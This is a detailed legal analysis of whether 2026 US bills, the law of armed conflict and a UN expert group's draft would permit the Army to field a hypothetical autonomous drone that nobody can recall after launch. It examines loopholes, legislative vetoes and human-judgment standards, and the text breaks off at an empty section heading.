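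These duties cover more weapons than the sponsors probably intended. The duty to keep a means of intervention applies to "autonomy" in general, which the bill defines as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic, or self-governing within set boundaries. A missile that homes in on a tank its gunner has picked seems to fit this definition. The bill exempts unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, but not those that steer themselves to a chosen target. Read literally, it would require a recall command on fire-and-forget missiles that armies have used for decades, unless the Secretary of Defense applied the bill's exception for unmonitored weapons to each type.

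The bill's two "levels of human judgment" don't change the requirements for the drone. It belongs in Level 2, since a malfunction could kill people, but every requirement for Level 2 weapons also applies to Level 1 weapons. The levels have a legal consequence only for AI capabilities, a separate category from weapons, where Level 2 requires a privacy assessment. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill by Coons and Reed (2026), describes the levels as "scaling human oversight requirements to the level of risk posed". The bill contains no such scale for weapons, though the Pentagon could build one.

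### The exception for unmonitored weapons

Subsection (d) exempts ten categories of system, from mines to some missile defences. The last of them, paragraph (d)(10), could admit the drone. It applies to a weapon if:

- no human operator continuously monitors it;
- the Secretary has completed the bill's review and found the weapon "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than verified alternatives that involve continuous human supervision;
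- the Secretary has notified the congressional defence committees of the intended use, and none of them has objected within 30 days.

Comparing the drone with a supervised weapon is a better test than asking whether zero oversight is "appropriate". Because the benchmark is a different weapon, officials can't use the drone's lack of a receiver as its own justification. The test is also stricter than the sponsors' summary suggests. The summary says the bill requires a manual override until AI systems reach a reliability "comparable to manned systems", but the text requires the unmonitored weapon to be both safer and more reliable than the supervised one.

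It is still easy to make the comparison favor the unsupervised drone. Where jamming is heavy, a supervised drone may lose its link and achieve nothing, so the unsupervised one is almost automatically more reliable. Safety is harder to show, but the bill doesn't specify whose safety counts. A drone that lets soldiers stay further from the front could be safer for them but more dangerous for the farmers it flies over. And if no supervised alternative has passed the review, the Secretary has nothing to compare the drone with. The text gives no indication whether the condition would then be impossible or trivially easy to meet.

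The exception also has no limits on target or place. A drone that attacks people in a town can qualify on the same terms as a torpedo that attacks submarines in a closed military zone. Ordinary verifications under the bill expire after three years, but this expiry does not apply to exempted weapons. The Secretary would therefore never have to repeat the comparison, even if engineers later built a supervised drone that performed better.

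The bill requires the supervised alternatives to be "verified", but for the unmonitored weapon it requires only that the Secretary act "after completing review". A Secretary could therefore argue that the unmonitored weapon must undergo the review but need not pass it. The better reading is that it must pass, because the bill treats "review and verification" as a single process throughout, though using the same word for both weapons would have been clearer.

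The condition that nobody monitors the weapon creates an odder problem. Suppose the Army sends a second aircraft to film the drone, and an operator watches the footage for the whole 40 minutes but cannot stop the drone. The drone still lacks a means of intervention, so it breaches the general duty. But it no longer qualifies for the exception, because an operator now monitors it continuously. The Army could make it eligible again by switching off the camera. The sponsors surely didn't want this, and they could fix it by applying the exception to any weapon that nobody can stop.

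### What the exception leaves in force

Weapons that qualify for the exception are exempt from the policy in subsection (a), the duties in (b) and the review in (c). They are also exempt from the testing rules in (f), which cover only systems subject to the policy. The bill therefore drops its fullest testing requirements for weapons that nobody can correct in flight. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have no duty under the bill to test the drone against an adaptive enemy in realistic conditions. The drone would still get some scrutiny, because the Secretary must complete the (c) review, which covers test plans and demonstrated training, before granting the exception.

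The one remaining restraint is subsection (e)(3), which bars autonomous weapons from employing lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The exception doesn't mention subsection (e), so the drone must still meet this requirement even with nobody watching it.

The exception can cover lethal weapons only if appropriate human judgment is possible without monitoring. If the phrase in (e)(3) required someone to watch the weapon, the ban would forbid every lethal weapon that the exception admits, and the exception would be useful only for non-lethal ones. Courts are reluctant to read one clause of a statute in a way that leaves another with little effect. Subsection (b) is further evidence, because it lists judgment, monitoring and the means of intervention as three separate duties. The last two would be needless if judgment already included them.

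The inference is strong but not conclusive, since the exception would still have some effect for unmonitored drones that only jam radars. The sponsors' summary is also evidence against it, because it explains appropriate human judgment as operators keeping the ability to monitor a system and manually switch it off. A judge who gave weight to that explanation would have to accept that the sponsors wrote an exception for lethal weapons and removed most of its effect a page later.

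On the more natural reading, the Coons-Reed bill lets a weapon operate without oversight after launch in the cases the exception covers, but never allows a lethal launch without human judgment. A commander who sent the drone into an area without knowing what kinds of things it would attack could violate (e)(3) even if the Secretary had approved the weapon. This is close to the Pentagon's existing position, except that the Secretary would have to make a finding and send it to Congress.

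### The committee objection and *INS v. Chadha*

The part of the exception that gives Congress a say is probably unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. The House of Representatives cancelled the suspension by resolution, using a statute that let either chamber of Congress do so. The Supreme Court struck down this power, known as a legislative veto, because Congress is legislating when it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress, and the Constitution requires a law to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto.

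The Coons–Reed clause looks harder to defend constitutionally than the one in *Chadha*, where a whole chamber had voted. Under Coons–Reed, any one of four committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber) could object on its own and bar the Secretary from using a weapon he could otherwise lawfully use. The bill doesn't specify what counts as an objection, so it might be a formal vote or a letter from the chair.

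The majority in *Chadha* rejected much the same argument that defenders of the clause could make. They could argue that a committee's objection leaves the law unchanged, because the general rule requires a means of intervention and the exception takes effect only if the committees stay silent. Justice Byron White reasoned similarly in his *Chadha* dissent, where the general rule was that Chadha should leave the country. Congress's broad power to regulate the armed forces is also unlikely to make the clause constitutional. Congress has broad power over immigration too, and the Court held that it must still use that power through the procedure for making laws.

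The drone's legal status depends more on what would remain of the exception if a court struck out the committees' power to object. In *Chadha* the Court struck out the veto and kept the rest of the provision. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), it held that the remainder normally survives unless Congress clearly would not have enacted it alone. On that approach, the Secretary would have to notify the committees and wait 30 days, but could then field the drone even if they objected. A court could instead strike down the whole exception, making the drone illegal, if it concluded that Congress would never have allowed unmonitored weapons without keeping a check on them. That conclusion is plausible, but the usual presumption is against it.

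There may never be a lawsuit, because it is hard to see who could bring one. Congress has kept writing committee vetoes into statutes since 1983. Presidents signing such bills have often declared that they will treat the vetoes as requests for notice, but departments have often respected an objection anyway because the same committees set their budgets. The clause could therefore work as a political check even if it fails as a legal one. It would be weakest against a Secretary determined to use the weapon, when the committees would most want it to work.

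Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill avoids the problem. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, a defence secretary who wanted to use or field a fully autonomous weapon would have to ask Congress to pass a joint resolution of approval. A joint resolution passes both chambers and goes to the president, so *Chadha* is no obstacle. Inaction by Congress would also block the weapon, whereas Coons–Reed lets a weapon go ahead if the committees are too busy to look at it. However, Congress would have to find time to vote on individual weapons, possibly during a war.

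### Kelly's bill and the weapon's own design

Senator Mark Kelly's bill uses a different central phrase, "ultimate human responsibility". The U.S. Senate text defines this as including the ability of a commander or operator "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Because of the "or", a weapon that someone can watch but not stop might pass, though the drone allows none of the three.

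The drone's maker would point to the words that follow, "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". The drone fails if the closing qualification applies only to the guarantee, but it may pass if the qualification applies to the whole ability to supervise and intervene. The bill's design requirements are clearer on this point and favor the drone. Weapons must allow supervision during a mission, include mechanisms for stopping the use of force, and have fail-safes that enable manual control, but each of these duties ends with "when appropriate given system design". All the design requirements also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

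Read literally, this makes the requirement depend on the weapon's design, so a manufacturer could comply by leaving out the feature the law was meant to require.

Under a more sensible reading, a reviewer would ask whether a weapon built for this job ought to have a link, and the drone might well fail that test. Its design also includes a 40-minute flight over ground that civilians may enter, which makes a stop command more important. Courts would have some reason to prefer this reading, because the literal one binds only designers who have already complied. But the text permits both readings, and Pentagon officials who want the weapon will usually be the ones applying it.

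Other parts of the bill support conflicting readings. Section 4 sets up a certification process for weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision", which would be strange if no such weapon could ever pass. But "capable of" may refer to weapons that can also work under supervision. Section 9 provides that the bill doesn't prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats "where human supervision remains part of the operational design". That provision would be unnecessary if the bill prohibited nothing, and it doesn't cover interceptors with no supervision. On balance, the drone could probably obtain a certificate, though a strict testing director would have grounds for refusing one.

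Kelly's fail-safe clause calls for manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack", but jamming blocks the signal an operator needs to control a distant drone. A cable would solve this over short distances. Otherwise, the useful fail-safes are automatic rather than manual, such as turning back or shutting down when the link drops.

The drone may have more trouble meeting a less noticed duty to keep records. Weapons must keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions that are good enough for a later review of whether the weapon complied. The qualification about system design doesn't apply to this duty. A drone that can't transmit destroys its records when it blows itself up, so the Army would have to argue that preserving them wasn't practicable. It could get some evidence from a second drone that films the strike, or from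 a hardened memory chip if its own troops ever reach the wreckage.

Congress could remove the circularity by replacing "when appropriate given system design" with a list of named exceptions. The designers would then have to fit the drone into one of those exceptions.

### The House bill

Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 17 July. Axios described it as ensuring that people make the final decision when the military uses lethal force, and Beyer said in a press release that no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. The bill's operative wording is weaker. It requires the Pentagon to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" when anyone decides to use one of these weapons with the intention of killing.

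That clause has two weaknesses when applied to the drone. Any one of its three options satisfies it, so the easiest is enough. It also covers the decision to use the system, which for the drone means the launch. A commander who signs the launch order has approved a decision to use the drone for a lethal purpose, and the drone may then select people to kill.

The bill's sponsors promised to make the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" a clear legal requirement, but the phrase appears nowhere in the text. The long title refers instead to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", and the section that would become law refers only to "human command responsibility", which it leaves undefined. The bill preserves Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation" alongside its own rules, so the Pentagon could still remove "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the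 directive without violating the statute.

Two other clauses are harder to reconcile with the drone. One requires the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon. Nobody can terminate the drone's search. The Army could still name an officer, but it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for doing the impossible, so the clause arguably assumes a weapon that someone can stop.

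The strictest requirement applies only for the first five years after enactment. During that time, a commander or operator must verify "any target" of the system with a secondary source, or with data not generated exclusively by AI. If "target" means an individual vehicle, the weapon would be unlawful, because no one can verify the vehicle before the drone finds it or communicate with the drone afterwards. If it can mean a group, such as a tank company that a human scout has just reported, the commander could verify it before launch, and the drone would meet the requirement as long as it attacked only that company. Using the drone to search for any armoured vehicle in the area would be much harder to defend.

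On the strict reading, the drone would be illegal for five years and might become legal the next day, even if neither the weapon nor the war had changed. The sponsors may expect AI to be more trustworthy by then. They may also want a chance to revisit the rule, since the bill calls for a Pentagon report within a year on how often the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force.

American missile defence systems are exempt from all of this, as is any other "defense system" designed to engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" that an enemy uses against the United States or its forces. "Other weapons" is loose enough to include an artillery piece shelling American troops, so the maker of a drone that hunts artillery could call it a defence system. A court would probably limit the phrase to things like rockets and drones in flight, but the sponsors could have put that limit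 in the text. The exemption also doesn't require supervision, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires it for the defensive weapons it exempts from senior review.

### Slotkin, Schiff and the waiver

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". If this requires at least some supervision, the Pentagon could not use the drone to kill. But if "appropriate levels" applies to supervision as well as judgment, the Pentagon could again argue that the appropriate level is zero. The anthropologist Roberto González told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined word "appropriate" was a "loophole" that would probably make the law meaningless.

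The bill gives the Pentagon less need to argue that no supervision was appropriate, because the Secretary could waive the limit by demonstrating "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. Using a waiver is more honest than making that argument, since the Secretary has to admit that the weapon does not meet the normal rule. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the exceptions in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills were very strict, though he conceded that a determined department will always find a way around Congress. For weapons that could kill civilians with almost no human involvement, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict preferred a vote by Congress to a waiver.

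U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June. According to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*, it would give a human commander the final say on any course of action an autonomous weapon takes. This would rule out a drone that cannot be stopped after launch, unless the launch order counts as the final say on everything the drone does afterwards.

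| Bill | Could the Army field the drone? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Coons–Reed | Yes, through the exception | Whether it is safer and more reliable than a supervised weapon |
| Kelly | Probably, with a certificate | Whether a missing receiver counts as "system design" |
| Beyer–Barrett–Jacobs | Doubtful for five years, probably yes afterwards | Whether a "target" can be a group that a commander verifies before launch |
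| Slotkin | Probably only with a waiver | Whether appropriate supervision can be none |
| Gillibrand | Only after a vote of Congress | Whether both chambers approve, and whether the use counts as defensive, which the bill exempts |
| Schiff | Probably not | Whether a "final say" can come before launch |

### What the Senate committee adopted

Congress enacts a large defence authorization act almost every year, and members try to attach their proposals to it, so none of these bills needed to pass by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Arms Control Today reported that this version took most of its framework from Coons–Reed and added substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows three relevant sections. Section 1647 has the same heading as the main section of Coons–Reed, section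 1651 concerns guidance and a prohibition on the use of certain AI, and section 1653 sets "requirements for human oversight of use of force".

The committee's bill kept the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the ban in the same words that Coons and Reed had used. Arms Control Today lists supervision, intervention and manual fail-safes among the committee's requirements but does not mention the qualification about system design. The committee may have removed those words, or the news summary may have left them out for space.

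The difference could determine whether the drone is legal. Coons and Reed's exception lifts only the duties in their own section. If the committee kept it unchanged and put Kelly's requirements in a separate section, the Secretary could use the exception for the drone and still have to show that the drone allowed ultimate human responsibility. Kelly's qualification would let the Secretary answer that intervention was not appropriate for this design. Without that qualification, the drone would probably be illegal despite the exception, unless a court decided that the committee couldn't have meant to give permission in one section and withdraw it in another.

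The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Kelly, Slotkin and Gillibrand among the nine Democrats who voted against it. The bill also authorized about $1.15 trillion in defence spending, so their votes are poor evidence of their views on the weapons language. Slotkin had earlier said she expected the bill to include her text, and took that as a sign of agreement between the parties.

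### The negotiated bill of December

The Senate committee's bill then stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, as LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records. The House passed its version on 22 July. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reported that the House version ordered updates to the Pentagon's policies on AI and autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human oversight. The negotiators therefore started from a Senate text with duties and prohibitions and a House text that mostly required the Pentagon to revise its own rules.

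On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which it described as a product of the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Neither heading suggests a general rule on human judgment. It is unclear from the committee's announcement whether the negotiators kept, changed or dropped the Senate's sections on autonomous weapons, including the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

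If they dropped those sections without replacing them, the drone's approval would still depend mainly on Directive 3000.09. If they kept the ban but not the duty to retain a means of intervention, Congress would have written "appropriate" into law, but the Pentagon could still argue that the commander's judgment before launch was enough for a drone with no receiver.

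## Whether the law of armed conflict sets a minimum

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the 2026 bills set a minimum level of human involvement that every autonomous weapon must allow. But American forces must also obey the law of armed conflict, which the Pentagon cannot change by issuing a new directive. If that law sets a minimum, no lower level of human judgment can be "appropriate." No treaty in force mentions human judgment over autonomous weapons, so the minimum would have to come from older rules on attacks in general, whose drafters could assume that a person was carrying out the attack.

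### Three rules and the decisions they require

The rules appear mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at enemy fighters and military objectives. Whoever applies it must decide whether a particular person or thing is a lawful target at that moment. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is military by nature, so software can do much of this assessment by recognising tanks. A farmhouse becomes a target through its use, when a machine-gun crew fires from it, and may stop being one when the crew leaves. Soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender.

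Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. A drone's camera might show a bus beside a fuel truck, but not how much military advantage destroying the truck would bring, which depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying it may help a great deal on the morning of an enemy offensive, but hardly at all once the enemy has called off the offensive.

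Precautions in attack require a decision about alternatives. An attack on a military objective can be unlawful even when the civilian losses are not excessive, if the attacker could have achieved as much by striking at night, after the workers next door had gone home.

### Article 57 and the duty to cancel

Article 57 of the protocol contains the detailed rules on precautions. The last column of the table below applies them to the Army's imaginary drone, which has no radio receiver and searches an area for 40 minutes, looking for armoured vehicles.

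| Part of Article 57 | Duty | Whom the text names | For a drone nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take constant care to spare civilians | No one | Covers the whole operation, including how the unit uses the drone |
| 2(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military | Those who plan or decide on the attack | They must study the area before launch |
| 2(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm | The same people | They must consider a drone with a radio link |
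| 2(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching an attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm | The same people | Their forecast must cover all 40 minutes |
| 2(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves to be wrong or the harm excessive | No one | Disputed |
| 2(c) | Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | No one | Any warning must come before launch |

The duty to cancel an attack, in paragraph 2(b), applies when "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that civilian losses would be excessive. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol explains that this duty falls mainly on the people carrying out the attack, who may see something the planners could not.

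An attack in 1999 shows how much the duty depends on time and information. On 12 April a NATO aircraft struck a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, with a weapon that a crew member steered remotely by video. A passenger train moved onto the bridge just before impact. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said that the crew member saw it with less than a second to go, while the committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought he had at most seven or eight seconds. The crew then aimed a second weapon at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the second strike was reckless. The crew knew about the train by then, but a unit that had launched a drone with no link would not have known.

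Suppose a bus of refugees drives into the drone's search area 20 minutes after launch. Paragraph 2(b) might require that someone be able to call the drone off, or it might bind only people who already have that ability.

The narrower interpretation has strong support. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law describes a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel. Military practice also fits this interpretation. An artillery shell can fly for more than a minute and gunners cannot call it back, yet no government considers howitzers illegal for that reason.

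Supporters of a broader duty can point out that paragraph 2(b) does not specify who must act. On their interpretation, the duty attaches to the attack, so the state must arrange for someone to fulfil the duty. Otherwise, a military could escape it by buying weapons without receivers. The phrase "becomes apparent" raises a similar problem, because a unit that switched off its cameras would notice less and so have fewer obligations than one that kept watching.

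These are good reasons to dislike the narrow interpretation, but a general duty to keep every weapon recallable would also outlaw artillery shells and fire-and-forget missiles, and governments clearly never agreed to that. The duty in paragraph 2(a)(ii) to choose weapons that minimise harm does require supervision in some cases. A commander breaches it by choosing an unsupervised drone when a supervised one is available and would do the job equally well, and supervision would probably save civilians. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor and a prominent defender of the legality of autonomous weapons, accepted a version of this point in 2013.

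This duty requires comparing the weapons the commander has in stock, so it sets no fixed minimum. A commander whose army never bought a drone with a link has no better drone to choose, but can still wait, pick a smaller area or leave the target alone. Heavy jamming would weaken the comparison further, as it does under the Coons–Reed exception.

An automatic abort might also satisfy paragraph 2(b). The text requires cancellation without specifying that a person must perform it. A drone that broke off its attack whenever its sensors detected a bus or a red cross emblem would therefore arguably comply, but only for the dangers its programmers had anticipated.

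Much also depends on whether the launch begins a single attack or each dive on a vehicle is a separate one. Article 36's standard raised the same question. If the dives are separate attacks, somebody has to plan or decide on each one, and after launch nobody does. The protocol doesn't define precisely what counts as one attack, but it limits how much an attacker can group together. Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. By analogy, a commander who sends a swarm to hunt vehicles scattered among houses should have difficulty calling the whole operation one attack. The claim is much easier to accept if the swarm is sent against a single armoured column in open country.

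### The duties the United States accepts

The United States signed Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, and President Ronald Reagan announced in 1987 that he would not submit it to the Senate for approval. Article 57 therefore doesn't bind American forces as treaty law. They are bound by customary law, the rules that states follow consistently because they regard them as legal obligations.

The United States accepts the three main rules on that basis. In 1987 Michael Matheson, then the State Department's deputy legal adviser, said that the United States supported the principles that militaries take all practicable precautions to minimise incidental civilian harm and that they not carry out clearly disproportionate attacks. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also treats distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding, and discusses cancelling or suspending an attack on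 new information as one such precaution. The American duty to cancel or suspend an attack is therefore close to Britain's, since a commander with no means of recall can say that cancelling was not feasible.

In 2023 the department added a stricter requirement to the manual. Commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Nobody will have information about the particular vehicle an unsupervised drone finds, so it has to concern the area and the class of target. Knowing that vehicles of a certain appearance in a particular valley that afternoon are enemy armour might be enough, but knowing only that there are trucks on a particular road would not be.

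The United States is also a party to the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered. This prohibition is directly relevant to autonomous weapons that seek out and attack people.

### A legal analysis or a human evaluation

Neither Protocol I nor customary law uses the phrase "human judgment", and lawyers disagree about whether the three rules imply it.

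Some treat the rules as tests that an attack either passes or fails, regardless of whether a person or a machine applies them. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned use of force against coded legal constraints and block any that broke them. If the software made fewer mistakes than a tired 20-year-old soldier, requiring the soldier to decide would lead to more civilian deaths. The Swiss lawyer Marco Sassòli took this possibility seriously in a 2014 article, partly because machines do not fire out of fear or anger. But he concluded that even a perfect machine could not apply the proportionality rule unless its users constantly updated it about operations and plans, because the value of a target changes with the course of the battle.

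A drone without a receiver cannot meet Sassòli's condition. Its defenders can't rely on the drone to weigh a target's value in flight, so they have to argue that the commander weighed it sufficiently before launch.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the rules bind people and that people must apply them. Treaties impose duties on states and individuals, and only they can answer for breaking them. Words such as "excessive" and "feasible" require evaluating a particular situation, which differs from recognising an object. Because situations change, people must make that evaluation close enough to the attack for its assumptions still to hold when the weapon strikes. In practice, this requires the limits and supervision that Boulanin and colleagues described. In August, ICRC (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and proposed limiting the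 rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

Hardly anyone rejects the claim that the law binds people. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), lists it among the points the group had provisionally agreed on. The Pentagon's manual makes the same claim but draws a very different conclusion from it, that the rules do not require a weapon to make legal determinations, even if the weapon can make factual ones such as whether to fire. Under the manual, the commander makes the legal determination when deciding to use the weapon.

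The two sides mostly disagree about how old an evaluation may be at the time of the strike. The Red Cross's argument depends on the claim that evaluations become outdated, which is a strong claim wherever civilians can move. But no legal text sets a limit. A delay of a minute is plainly acceptable, since artillery requires it, and a delay of a year plainly is not. Whether 40 minutes is acceptable depends on the roads, the time of day and who lives nearby. The Red Cross has shown that a person must make an evaluation that remains valid until the strike, but not that a person must evaluate every strike.

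Some campaigners rely instead on the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. It places people not protected by a specific treaty rule under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause. The clause prevents governments from claiming that something is allowed just because no treaty bans it, but lawyers disagree about whether it can forbid a weapon by itself. It is too general to be used to determine how much human involvement would be enough.

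### Crootof's floor

In a 2016 article on "meaningful human control", Rebecca Crootof tried to derive a minimum from existing law without resolving this dispute. Because the phrase is vague, it could weaken existing protections if a government claimed that its weapon was under meaningful human control and treated that as sufficient. Crootof proposed interpreting the phrase in light of the rules already in force. On her reading, meaningful human control cannot permit a use of force that violates distinction, proportionality or feasible precautions, and states can add further requirements to that minimum.

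The argument also applies easily to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive separately requires anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war, so an unlawful level of judgment could hardly be appropriate. The remaining question is whether that law ever requires some human intervention.

The law does not require a recall command for a torpedo hunting submarines in a closed military zone, where the command would protect no civilians. The Army's drone is a harder case. If the commander has watched the valley all morning and the only road is blocked, a forecast of who will be there may well hold for 40 minutes. If refugees are using the road, the commander cannot reasonably expect to know who will be near an armoured vehicle half an hour later, which makes it very hard to show that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The launch could then be unlawful unless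 someone can watch the drone and stop it. But the law would require that ability only if nothing else could make the attack lawful, and a shorter search, a smaller warhead or a closed road might also be enough.

Weapons that select people raise the most serious difficulty. Article 41 of Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as surrendering, captured or too badly wounded to fight. Choosing the area in advance, as the Ukrainian unit near Chasiv Yar reportedly did, cannot protect such people. A gunner shelling a position may also kill wounded men he never sees, but a drone's camera is trained on the individual it is about to kill. It is therefore much harder to argue that no one "should" have recognised a raised pair of hands merely because the user chose a weapon whose camera nobody was watching.

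In the earlier notation, the legal minimum requires *h*₁ (involvement before activation) to be above zero in every attack, because someone must decide to launch and must know enough to apply the three rules. It requires *h*₂ (involvement during operation) to be above zero only where planning and automatic limits cannot keep the attack lawful. The minimum therefore rules out reading "appropriate" as no human judgment at all, but it doesn't create a general duty to keep weapons recallable.

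Crootof's minimum is also imprecise, because "excessive", "feasible" and "apparent" are standards much like the Pentagon's "appropriate". They would not give a reviewer a firmer test.

### The text that diplomats drafted

Governments could agree on a clearer minimum. The expert group in Geneva, chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft whose central requirement was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without such judgement and control.

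By December 2025 the wording was softer. Such judgment and control was "needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and states "should" secure it through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
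- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation;
- a defined perimeter, with use restricted to military objects.

The "and/or" matters most for weapons that nobody can stop. The Army's drone has a self-destruct timer, which would satisfy one of the measures even if no human could intervene, and its search area and target type would satisfy others. The same draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, so a careless launch would still have been illegal. But the December text, which many governments regarded as a modest compromise, would not have ruled out weapons that no human can stop.

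The version the group took into its final session may have been a little stricter. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, Bonnie Docherty listed the elements of the draft's paragraph on human control, including "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. Docherty urged governments to keep these elements and to add the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Without that word, a government could claim that software supplied the control. ICRC (2026) defended the draft's prohibitions and warned against weakening its definition of the weapons.

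### Who objected to which words

The American delegation had objected to the word "control" as early as its 2018 papers. In the last week of the talks, delegations also argued over other words. Some would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties, so he deleted one disputed paragraph, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for going further. The chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening.

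Larger cuts followed on the final day, 4 September. The United States and Russia forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which drew on a Washington Post investigation. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an account of the same investigation for China's state news agency, adds that requirements for weapons to operate in "predictable" and "reliable" ways, and for users to consider ethics, were cut. The meeting was closed. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

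The American position seems inconsistent with American policy. As Tan noted, the deleted passages resembled parts of the 2023 directive, and "Reliable" is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One possible explanation is that some delegations thought such terms had no agreed meaning in the law of armed conflict. Another is that words in an international text are much harder to take back than words in a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite at any time.

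Turkey, which like the United States is not a party to Protocol I, accepted the text only with a list of reservations. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standards and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The word order suggests that "human" may no longer have applied to "control", although Docherty had wanted it to. Turkey's statement binds no other government, but it shows that a country could join the consensus while believing it had conceded little.

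The group did make progress on the definition. The adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. The chair put on record that the test is a weapon's capability, whatever its designers intended. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target, and the system decides which members of that class to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. Directive 3000.09 draws almost the same line between a tank formation and a model of tank.

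The definition also has problems. Aurel Sari pointed out on EJIL: Talk! that it covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network of shared sensors, the combination that makes up the weapon may change from one strike to the next, so a supervisor could be watching one part of a system while another part picks the target.

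Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the final report did not reflect all of the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

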